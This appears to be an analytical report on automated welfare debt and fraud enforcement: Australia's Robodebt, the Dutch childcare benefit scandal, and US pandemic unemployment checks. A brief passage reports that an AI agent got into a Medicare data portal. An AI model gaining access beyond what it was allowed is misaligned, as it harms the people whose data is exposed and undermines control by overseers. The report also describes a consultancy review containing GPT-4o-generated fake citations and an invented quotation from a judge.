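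The Royal Commission found no "meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this first online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). Holmes also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*), though officials had chosen the rule itself.

The department later brought people back into the process. So many recipients needed help that it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, which undid much of the saving. But it continued to average recipients' incomes. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the phase that began in early 2017 and 247,459 in the one that began in October 2018, so about four-fifths of the reviews took place after the faults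 had become national news.

Some of the people accused of owing money died by suicide. Individual deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but neither department substantively reviewed the scheme in response.

### Why outside checks didn't stop it

In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to Tudge to explain how averaging produced wrong debts. Tudge also went on television that month to warn welfare recipients, "We will find you, we will track you down". By January 2017, newspapers were reporting on many people with demonstrably wrong debts. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but ministers defended it.

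People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services then followed the tribunal's directions in that person's case, usually by getting better evidence, but continued to average everyone else's income. Michigan's agency had treated its lost appeals in the same way. If Human Services thought the rulings were mistaken, it should have referred them to Social Services, which could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, though an appeal risked an authoritative ruling on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, so few outsiders knew how often Human Services was losing.

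The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. In a new legal opinion that year, a Social Services lawyer wrote that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case law. Social Services gave the Ombudsman this opinion, but officials held back the 2014 advice until his staff pressed for it. They then explained the contradiction by falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the tax office's figures. Recipients could already do so under the original plan.

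In April 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the system's letters, website and user support, but he did not question whether averaging was lawful. Human Services officials had contributed a good deal to his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

Deception doesn't fully explain this result. In July 2017, Meers and colleagues noted that the law used fortnightly income and that averaging gave an approximate figure, yet they described the debts as accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. By that standard, the imaginary woman's A$5,850 debt is also accurate, because the department knew only that she had earned A$26,000 in a year. They added that the system would calculate an accurate debt if the recipient could enter the right data, which is true, but the 2015 trial had already shown that most people didn't respond.

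The tax office could also have questioned the scheme, which relied on its data. One of its officials told the Royal Commission that the office had taken no specific steps to ensure that every use of the data was lawful under social security law.

Meanwhile, lawyers kept concluding that averaging was unlawful. The barrister Peter Hanks said so at a legal conference in July 2017. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Human Services' general counsel was in the audience and passed a summary to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Social Services neither acted on the draft nor asked the firm to finalise it.

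The scheme ended only when recipients went to the Federal Court. The first case, *Masterton*, began in early 2019. Government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied, and wrote that Masterton's case "does not appear to be hopeless". Holmes called this a roundabout way of saying that she might win. The department chose to recalculate her debt from other evidence rather than argue for averaging and get a ruling. The new figure was zero, and the department hoped that this would end the case.

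The government asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he replied in September 2019 that averaged data could not by itself support a conclusion that someone owed money. The government settled a second case, *Amato*, that November, and the court declared that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

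### The corruption findings

Holmes had referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency in a sealed chapter of her report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had misled people who could check the scheme. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

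The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. It investigated particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 rather than re-examining the whole scheme. It decided whether each person's conduct was corrupt under the relevant statute, not whether anyone did their job well.

Nobody will be prosecuted over the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings. The Commission made them on the balance of probabilities and concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not have used some key admissions because witnesses had made them during the investigation.

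### Counting the debts, the people and the money

Most of the published totals for Robodebt fit together, although they look inconsistent. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* says that the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of A$4,000 each, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Adding these two amounts would probably count the refunded money twice, because the write-off total is so close to the Senate's total for all debts that it almost certainly includes what people had already paid. If it does, the government had collected a little under half of what it demanded.

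Larger counts of people are harder to reconcile. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* refers to 526,000 people who received demands for money they did not owe. These counts may include people whose debts did not depend on averaging, so 433,000 is the better figure for those whose debts did. Some of the 433,000 had probably been overpaid, but the government had not shown by how much.

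Robodebt lost the government money. The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion as it extended the scheme to more years, but it saved A$406 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'*. Running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971.4 million, according to a Royal Commission figure that Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services, read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The difference is a net loss of A$565.2 million, which Eureka Street reports as the scheme's cost.

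The government also settled two class actions. It settled the first in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and paid A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists this separately from the A$1.2 billion often quoted for the settlement of the debts. Most of the larger sum consisted of cancelled debts and refunds of money the government should never have taken.

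Recipients later reopened the matter using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people stand to receive payments, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, which would average A$3,800 each if the whole sum reached them. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments from income tax and benefit income tests, as recorded in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, some people could have lost benefits because of the compensation.

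### Payments cancelled after the law had changed

Another automated system for Australian welfare recipients, the Targeted Compliance Framework, began in 2018. Unemployed people collect demerits if they miss appointments or don't meet their job-search requirements, and those who keep failing can lose their payments. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give officials discretion over whether to impose the most severe penalty, cancellation, so that they could consider someone's circumstances first.

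The agencies did not update their process after Parliament changed the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that they had cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024 without properly applying the new discretion. Under Robodebt, officials had changed the process without a change in the law, but in both cases the software applied a rule that Parliament had not authorised.

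Pressure to process more cases is unlikely to explain these cancellations. There were 964 of them, or about 36 a month for the whole country, few enough for an official to read every file. Unlike the old rule, the new one required someone to consider the individual, and for more than two years nobody made sure this happened.

The employment department began suspending the penalties in 2024. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe would resume in late October 2026. The department said it was making the "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government still had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

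### A review with invented references

While the penalties were on hold, the department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to check whether the compliance system did what the law required. Deloitte's assurance review, which the department published in 2025, found that the software had faults and that the system's rules were often hard to trace back to the legislation.

Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that some works cited in the review did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a judge in *Amato*, the case that had helped end Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosing that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for part of the work. It also refunded part of its fee.

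Only this part of Australia's story involved generative AI. Its errors did not cut anyone's payments, but they weakened the review as a check on the department's software. The department had commissioned the review because it could not be sure that the software followed the law, and it received a document that misquoted the law. Deloitte and the department maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings. They may well be right, since the Ombudsman separately found that the system no longer matched the law. But a reader of the first version would have had to look up every reference to know which legal claims had support, and the department had paid Deloitte to do that sort of checking.

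### What the government has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automation, and the government has not fully carried out either. Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent law for automated decisions across government. Under it, agencies that automate should also give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

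The government accepted both in November 2023, which was easy because the recommendations only asked it to "consider" these things. It went a little further on the first and said it had committed to developing a legal framework. Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*), which was much the same task it had taken on almost three years earlier.

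Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026 rather than keep waiting for the government to act. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected, and it would generally forbid automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Such a rule is directly relevant to the 964 cancelled payments. The government is unlikely to support the bill. The Attorney-General's office said consultations were continuing to ensure that its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

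The government has promised a framework and Parliament has passed one relevant measure, so The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* is slightly too harsh in saying there is still no government commitment to introduce safeguards. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. This gives people some of the transparency that Holmes wanted, but it doesn't create a new right of review or an auditor. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government proposed the regulator in November 2026, after an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal.

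The government has done more on recommendations that aren't specifically about automation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says it has implemented those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The budget recommendations included requiring that ministers see any legal advice on whether a plan needs legislation. Officials had kept such advice out of the 2015 Cabinet proposal. The government also funded the return of the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how agencies make decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*.

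Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose article on averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. That seems right about the savings target, at least. A minister who wants to recover a billion dollars from old welfare payments must now show Cabinet the legal advice, but can still set the target before anyone knows how many people owe the money.

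The government has also improved its evidence of what recipients earn. Most employers now report wages through Single Touch Payroll, and Centrelink uses the data to pre-fill recipients' income reports. If that data is right, neither the recipient nor an official has to reconstruct years-old earnings from payslips, and the agency has much less reason to estimate fortnightly income by dividing a year's pay by 26.

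## The Netherlands: childcare benefit recovery and risk scoring

In 2018 it emerged that the Dutch tax administration had for years wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and demanded back what it had paid, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The Dutch risk model only chose applications for officials to check by hand, whereas Robodebt's software calculated false debts by itself. The model learned from earlier cases, so it was a simple form of AI, unlike the fixed rules in Michigan and Australia. But the debts were so large because the law was interpreted to mean that a family that couldn't account for a small part of its childcare costs lost the whole benefit.

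### How a gap of €500 became a debt of €22,500

Parents paid a nursery or childminder, and the state covered a share that depended on their income, the hours and price of care, and the number of children. The tax administration's benefits department paid this money in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settled the final amount after the year ended. A parent who got a pay rise could therefore owe money without having done anything wrong.

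Much larger debts came from two laws, according to *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly, "blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The childcare law required parents to pay part of the cost but didn't make clear what should happen if something was missing. The benefits department decided that even a missing signature or a wrong date of birth removed the right to any benefit. Officials read the second law, on recovery, as requiring them to reclaim everything once they had set the benefit at zero.

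Suppose a family's childcare costs €25,000 a year and the state covers 90% (these figures are invented). The family receives €22,500 and has to pay the other €2,500 itself, but when checked, it can prove only €24,500 in payments.

repayment in proportion to the gap = €22,500 − (90% × €24,500) = €450

repayment under the all-or-nothing reading = €22,500

Until 2011 the department checked applications only after it had paid, sometimes up to five years later. A family that made the same mistake five years in a row would owe €112,500 instead of €2,250. In the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the inquiry, spoke of actual letters demanding €125,000 at short notice. Milton Moreira Moreno, who had to take a job at 14 to help his family, testified that without the job they would have had nothing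 to eat.

Senior tax officials had tried to soften the rule. In 2012 the department was in court over De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose clients had used gifts to avoid paying their own contribution. Officials proposed that, if the department won, it should reclaim no more than that contribution, which would be €2,500 for the imaginary family. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, wrote "yes" in the margin. Two days later the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld full recovery. Officials then told Weekers that they had to follow the law and reclaim everything.

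They asked the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, to change the rules, but it refused. Its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, saw no need because the highest court had sided with the department. Weekers said he couldn't make exceptions himself, since the benefits law, unlike tax law, had no hardship clause. The recoveries began in June 2013. Peter Veld, who ran the tax administration, later testified that he could perhaps have refused to carry them out. The Council of State did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

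### Many claims, few staff and a savings target

Before the benefits system began, the tax administration warned that it wasn't equipped to run the system. From 2005 to 2010 it prioritized paying on time over checking whether payments were right. Demand also grew much faster than forecast. The number of children with childminders rose by 227% between 2005 and 2007, and in 2007 childcare benefit cost €0.5 billion more than planned. A new computer system was due in January 2009 but didn't arrive until December 2011.

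In 2010 the cabinet cut the tax administration's budget by €172.5 million a year, which brought recent cuts to €395 million a year. The benefits department got no extra staff and was supposed to clear its backlogs with the new computer system. The tax administration also moved its contact with the public online. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2021 that cuts had led many agencies to do this, and that the loss of personal contact made it harder for staff to help people with unusual problems.

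In its plan for 2011, the department proposed to question people less often before acting and to let more of them object afterwards. This saved officials' time, but a family could lose its benefit before anyone heard its explanation.

The coalition that took office in 2010 also wanted tougher enforcement across social security to save €180 million a year. The government's economic forecasters had arrived at this figure by a simple multiplication:

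(29,180 welfare fraud cases + 27,000 breaches in employee insurance) × €3,200 ≈ €180 million

The €3,200 was the average benefit over three months, the period for which the coalition wanted to withhold payments from welfare recipients who committed fraud. But the statisticians who produced the first number had counted every failure to report information as fraud, even if it was unintentional. Officials at the social affairs ministry doubted that even draconian penalties would bring in so much. The cabinet kept the target and assigned €25 million a year of it to childcare benefit, although the tax administration had estimated it could recover only €10 million there.

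### A model built over a long weekend

In 2012 the department began looking for a way to check applications before paying them. It asked the consultancy Deloitte to build a self-learning model, and on 16 April 2013 managers approved a pilot. Five days later the television programme *Brandpunt* reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. After the outcry, senior officials decided to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, over the weekend of the king's inauguration. They wrote no functional design and did not assess the privacy risks.

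The model scored applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit. Experienced staff chose the characteristics it considered, and Deloitte's method weighed them all at once. For childcare benefit, these included income, being single and the age of the applicant's citizen service number. Someone whose number was issued long after birth had probably immigrated. Nobody had tested beforehand whether these characteristics predicted errors or fraud.

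An earlier proposal gives an idea of how such scoring works. In a 2010 memo, an official suggested adding 30 points for a Nigerian or Dominican applicant, 5 for a single parent and 10 for a postcode considered risky, and subtracting 50 for anyone with assets. A single Nigerian mother in one of those postcodes would score 45, or −5 if she had some savings.

The 2013 model was meant to learn its weights from applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month the department's main computer system automatically turned draft awards into formal decisions, except for those picked out by risk selection, which an official checked by hand. The original purpose was to find applications likely to contain errors, but in practice officials confused likely error with likely fraud.

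The officials who checked cases had little idea why they had received them. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation for a high score. Deloitte noted in 2016 that people in the department didn't understand what the scores meant, that nobody was retraining the model regularly, and that staff were nevertheless using the scores for more and more purposes.

A model trained on its own selections can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups contain an error. Staff check 300 of 1,000 applications from the first group and 50 of 1,000 from the second, so they find 30 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. If the model treats unchecked applications as correct, it will rate the first group as six times as risky and keep selecting it for checks. The inquiry committee believed that repeated selection of the same groups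 had reinforced bias in this way. But it couldn't reconstruct the process because the finance ministry supplied only two training databases and none of the model's results.

At least from March 2016 to October 2018, the model also used nationality directly, raising the scores of childcare benefit applicants who were not Dutch. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch data protection authority, testified that Dutch nationality was irrelevant because people don't need it to receive the benefit. The department also had records of many Dutch citizens' second nationalities, but the model only distinguished Dutch applicants from others. Officials could also see an applicant's nationality when they checked a selected application by hand.

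### Other routes to suspicion

Besides the model, a separate filter could also bring parents under suspicion. Called "high benefit, high risk", it selected everyone whose benefits came to more than €20,000 a year. The tax administration had borrowed it from VAT, where checking large refunds makes sense. The largest childcare benefit payments went to parents with low incomes, so the filter picked out the poorest families.

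The department gave an advisory committee these figures in December 2019:

| | Highest-ranked group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |

People without Dutch nationality were nearly five times as common in the highest-ranked group. This doesn't prove that nationality itself raised their ranking, since they may have had lower incomes, and income made an even bigger difference. The government acknowledged in 2021 that benefit levels explained part of the pattern and that it couldn't rule out bias.

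In group investigations, a special team called CAF started with a tip about a childcare agency or another intermediary, and officials could then treat all of that intermediary's clients as suspects. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, one of the parents, later read in her file how staff had discussed the families at her childcare provider. She concluded that the staff simply wanted to punish all the families. Investigators did not use the risk model to choose these agencies, but they did use its scores to check whether many clients of an agency already under suspicion were high-risk. In December 2021, the government told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. It corrected this statement four months later.

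The tax administration also kept a blacklist, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, in which officials across the organisation recorded suspicions of fraud. It was a register, not a scoring model. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the blacklist in 2022.

### Teams that had to earn back their cost

After the Bulgarian fraud reports, the benefits department and the finance ministry's budget inspectors drew up a business case. From 2014 the department would receive €25 million a year for tighter checks, part of it for four new teams that mostly handled applications selected by the risk model. The interior ministry would get another €8 million for the population register and related services. The social affairs and interior ministries each paid half of the €33 million, and they expected to save at least as much in benefits.

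Anti-fraud work had to recover its own cost. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits department, told an earlier parliamentary inquiry that the ministries clearly wanted their money back.

The new teams found little fraud, so they looked for ordinary errors instead. The all-or-nothing reading made these errors valuable, because 1,250 complete refusals at €20,000 each would cover the department's €25 million. Correcting only the errors, at €450 each as in the earlier example, would have required about 55,600 cases.

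In September 2018 the department was behind its target, so its managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on people with benefits above €20,000, where each refusal counted for more toward the target. They staffed some of these checks with officials who had been handling objections. That December the department postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. This also helped the year's figures, because the department would not have to reverse any wrongful recoveries in those cases until the following year.

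Managers already wanted to get rid of the business case, but thought the ministries would be more willing to listen if they met the target first. The government later acknowledged another flaw in the target, which was that the department's checks appeared to save less money as it got better at preventing wrong applications.

A government advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner criticised this arrangement in 2020. The committee wrote that people would call it corruption if an official topped up his salary with the fines he imposed, and that funding an agency this way produced a kind of "moral corruption". The arrangement gave the agency an explicit financial reason to find against people, whereas the rising penalty fund in Michigan might have been incidental.

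### What the inquiries found

The data protection authority found in a 2020 report that the department had unlawfully kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It also found that the department had unlawfully used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud, and called both uses discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million for these violations in 2021. In January 2020 the department's system still held the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch people, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. The cabinet and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later concluded that there had been institutional racism at the tax administration.

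A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the benefits department, the lawmakers and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Like Donner's committee, it found that the business case had created a perverse incentive. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The committee that led the 2024 inquiry into why it had happened was unusually critical of parliament, considering that its members were MPs. Parliament had passed the childcare and benefits laws without fixing their flaws, even though some MPs had foreseen problems. In 2004 Mariëtte Hamer, a Labour MP, asked whether the tax administration could prevent parents from receiving too much for a long time and then having to repay it. The government assured MPs that the tax administration was the best body for the job, and MPs did not pursue the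 matter. They later pushed for harsher action against fraud.

The committee also held the administrative courts responsible, because judges knew what full recovery was doing to families and kept approving it. The recommendations in its English summary, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), include moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, giving people a right to personal contact with the government and abolishing the benefits system. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again.

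### The model, the law or the officials

There is a good case against the common description of the Dutch affair as a scandal about an algorithm. The first large recoveries with serious consequences date from 2008 to 2010, years before the risk-scoring model existed. The De Appelbloesem recoveries followed a court ruling, and the group investigations followed tips. When the model did select someone, an official still had to find something wrong, and what the family then owed depended on how officials and judges interpreted the law.

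The model still caused harm, because it helped decide who went through a check that could ruin them and directed those checks towards poor families, single parents and immigrants. The four new teams worked largely from the model's selections, and the department passed the model's scores to other investigators. When the department suggested addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, it gave only "childcare benefit risk" or "rent benefit risk" as the reason, so a weak statistical guess could look like evidence.

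Nobody can say how many families would have escaped without the model, because the necessary records are missing. The example of the invented family roughly separates the causes. A perfectly fair and accurate model could still have flagged its €500 gap, and the family would still have owed €22,500. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would have put it through an unfair check, but the family would have owed €450. Any discrimination would be a harm in itself, regardless of the debt. On this reasoning, the all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage, while the model did more to determine who suffered it.

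Officials can't blame everything on the law. In 2009 they were blocking payments on suspicion alone and tracking the blocks in an incomplete, outdated spreadsheet, so some families could go without benefits even after sending in the right information. An internal memo that year reported that staff sensed something was wrong but weren't allowed to depart from their instructions. Their manual checks, like those in Michigan, were therefore not a real human review.

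### Compensation and its own backlog

In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, expecting several thousand. By the deadline at the end of 2023, about 69,500 parents had applied, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. Officials finished assessing these applications at the end of 2025, and around 44,000 people received compensation. Each recognised victim got at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament. According to government answers reproduced on berthub.eu, about 60% received exactly €30,000, so the rest got roughly €56,000 on average.

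These payments come to about €1.8 billion. The whole redress operation also covers further damages, help with debts and support for families. As of March 2026, the government had budgeted €11.3 billion for the operation and expected to need no more than €11.6 billion, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the people who received compensation may not have been victims. At €30,000 or more each, their payments would total at least €600 million. The government had counted parents as victims if the department had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such letters, but successive state secretaries wouldn't let assessors use them. According to NL Times, NRC's sources said politicians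 and senior officials were afraid of seeming to mistreat parents again. The finance ministry didn't deny the number outright, but said it couldn't give a reliable one without reassessing every file.

The department had once refused families the whole benefit over a missing document, but the redress operation paid people without looking at documents it already had. Being too generous was the better mistake to make with people the state had wronged. Still, the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which also reported that the government won't ask for the money back.

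Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim further damages. The government wants to make each of them a final offer by the end of 2027, but it will probably miss this target. SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Over the remaining 15 months, that shortfall would leave more than 5,600 claims unfinished. Parents were waiting 180 days before SGH began work on their claims, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Slow handling of objections added to the delay, as the government acknowledged in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

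The cabinet promised in October to "hurry carefully". MPs complained that they saw no concrete action, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The number of claims could still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state had also acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim, because it could have foreseen that years of reclaiming benefits from their mother would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions to the government about the ruling (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

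## United States: unemployment claims since the 2020 surge

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, new unemployment claims in California rose from about 40,000 a week to an average of 500,000. Michigan's claims peaked at 77 times the normal weekly number. States hurried to pay people and lost a lot of money to fraud, then froze payments in bulk and cut off hundreds of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

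### Paying first

Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment and created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed people. States normally check a claim against payroll records and with the former employer, but self-employed people have neither. They could also claim for past weeks. A claim backdated by ten weeks would bring $6,000 from the supplement alone in the first payment, so a thief with a stolen identity had to get past the checks only once to collect that much.

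Michigan's checks were especially weak at the start. On 28 March 2020, the state's unemployment agency moved its entire Investigations Division to other work, including claims processing. From 5 April to 19 May, claimants could receive their first payment the day they filed, before a program called Fraud Manager had screened the claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) attributes this to a developer putting the steps in the wrong order. But according to the Detroit Free Press's *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* (2021), the agency turned the program off for a time to pay people faster. The agency acknowledges that, amid calls for quick payment, it left some fraud rules for the new federal benefits out of its system because they would have slowed the system down.

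Deloitte estimated that Michigan's unemployment agency paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion on potentially fraudulent claims from March 2020 to September 2021, about a fifth of the roughly $39 billion it had paid out by the end of 2021. Deloitte attributed $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion to likely imposters, who claim in someone else's name. The federal government had supplied 97% of the lost money, so the state lost little by paying claims too easily.

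GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Labor thought this was probably too high, and its inspector general put the figure at over $76 billion. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments. They had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's estimate.

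### Michigan freezes half a million claims

By July 2020 Michigan had flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud and frozen the payments, according to Bridge Michigan. The state's unemployment agency was still using MiDAS, the system behind the false fraud findings of 2013 to 2015. The agency's director, Steve Gray, had helped expose those findings as head of a law school clinic. Gray said the agency stopped the payments based on law enforcement information about how imposters behaved, not because it thought these claimants had necessarily committed fraud. He said it wanted honest claimants to be able to prove their identity quickly.

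Many claimants could not verify their identity. Tonya Bosman, a server in Detroit, tried to upload her identity documents more than 30 times and had to ask her landlord for more time to pay the rent. By 6 July the agency had resolved 445,000 of the flagged claims, and 95,000 were still frozen. It didn't disclose how many had turned out to be fraudulent.

Claims without complications moved quickly. In April, Michigan made 90% of its first payments within three weeks of finding someone eligible, which was better than before the pandemic. But it resolved only 20% of disputes over eligibility within three weeks, compared with 74% over the previous five years. We can therefore learn little from the average claimant's experience about what happened to people whose claims the computer had stopped.

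### California's manual checks

At first, California had the opposite problem of checking too much. Its Employment Development Department compared applicants' details with government records and sent about 40% of applications to staff, often because of missing information or a small discrepancy. Staff could process about 2,000 of these a day, but from May to July 2020 the department sent them 24,000 a day. In September the backlog reached 1.7 million claims, which would have taken staff more than two years to clear at their original pace, even if no new ones arrived.

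These checks found almost no fraud. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reported in *The 2022-23 Budget* that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. A team appointed by the governor concluded that the department had let fear of fraud outweigh everything else.

The argument for automation is strong because hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for rent and grocery money while officials examined discrepancies that almost never mattered. A faster identity check could help claimants without making fraud easier.

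In autumn 2020 the department adopted ID.me, a private identity service. Claimants submit a photo or video of themselves, and face-recognition software, a form of AI, compares it with their identity document. This let the department approve more claims without staff, and the backlog fell to about 500,000 by mid-November. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought ID.me had also reduced fraud. The size of that effect is hard to judge because suspicious PUA claims were already falling after the department stopped automatically backdating them in September.

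ID.me intruded on people's privacy more than its clients knew. It had led them to believe that it only matched each person's face with their own document, but in early 2022 its chief executive admitted that it had also been comparing faces against large databases. Privacy experts warn that such searches are prone to error and racial bias. The Legislative Analyst's Office still thought ID.me had been the right choice in the emergency, but advised legislators to look for alternatives before making its use permanent.

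### How a fraud score stopped a payment

ID.me checked new applicants, but the department also worried about the claims it had accepted earlier. In December 2020 it hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to go through nearly 10 million of them. A claim then went through these steps:

1. The contractor gave the claim a fraud score, using criteria that the department did not explain to legislators at the time.
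2. If the score was high, the department suspended the claimant's account. It did this to 1.4 million accounts around New Year's Eve, without warning.
3. From 6 January it sent out notices in batches. It directed about 1.1 million people to prove their identity, in most cases through ID.me.
4. Claimants who passed could get their benefits back. The department would permanently close the accounts of those who didn't verify their identity.

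No official could have read the files first. At 2,000 a day, 1.4 million files would have taken 700 days.

Identity verification slowed because so many people tried to complete it at once. According to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, hundreds of thousands of people had gone at least a month without benefits, and the department had to extend its deadline. KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get* quotes a finding that fewer than 1% of callers to the state's call centres reached staff.

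Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the results as of 18 February 2021 for the 1.1 million people told to verify their identities:

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or couldn't verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
| Started but hadn't finished | 10,000 |

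These figures leave roughly 90,000 people unaccounted for. The number of confirmed legitimate claims eventually rose to at least 600,000, so at least 55% of the 1.1 million flags were wrong. The other 45% were not all fraud. Someone whose benefits had already run out might ignore the email, just as a thief might.

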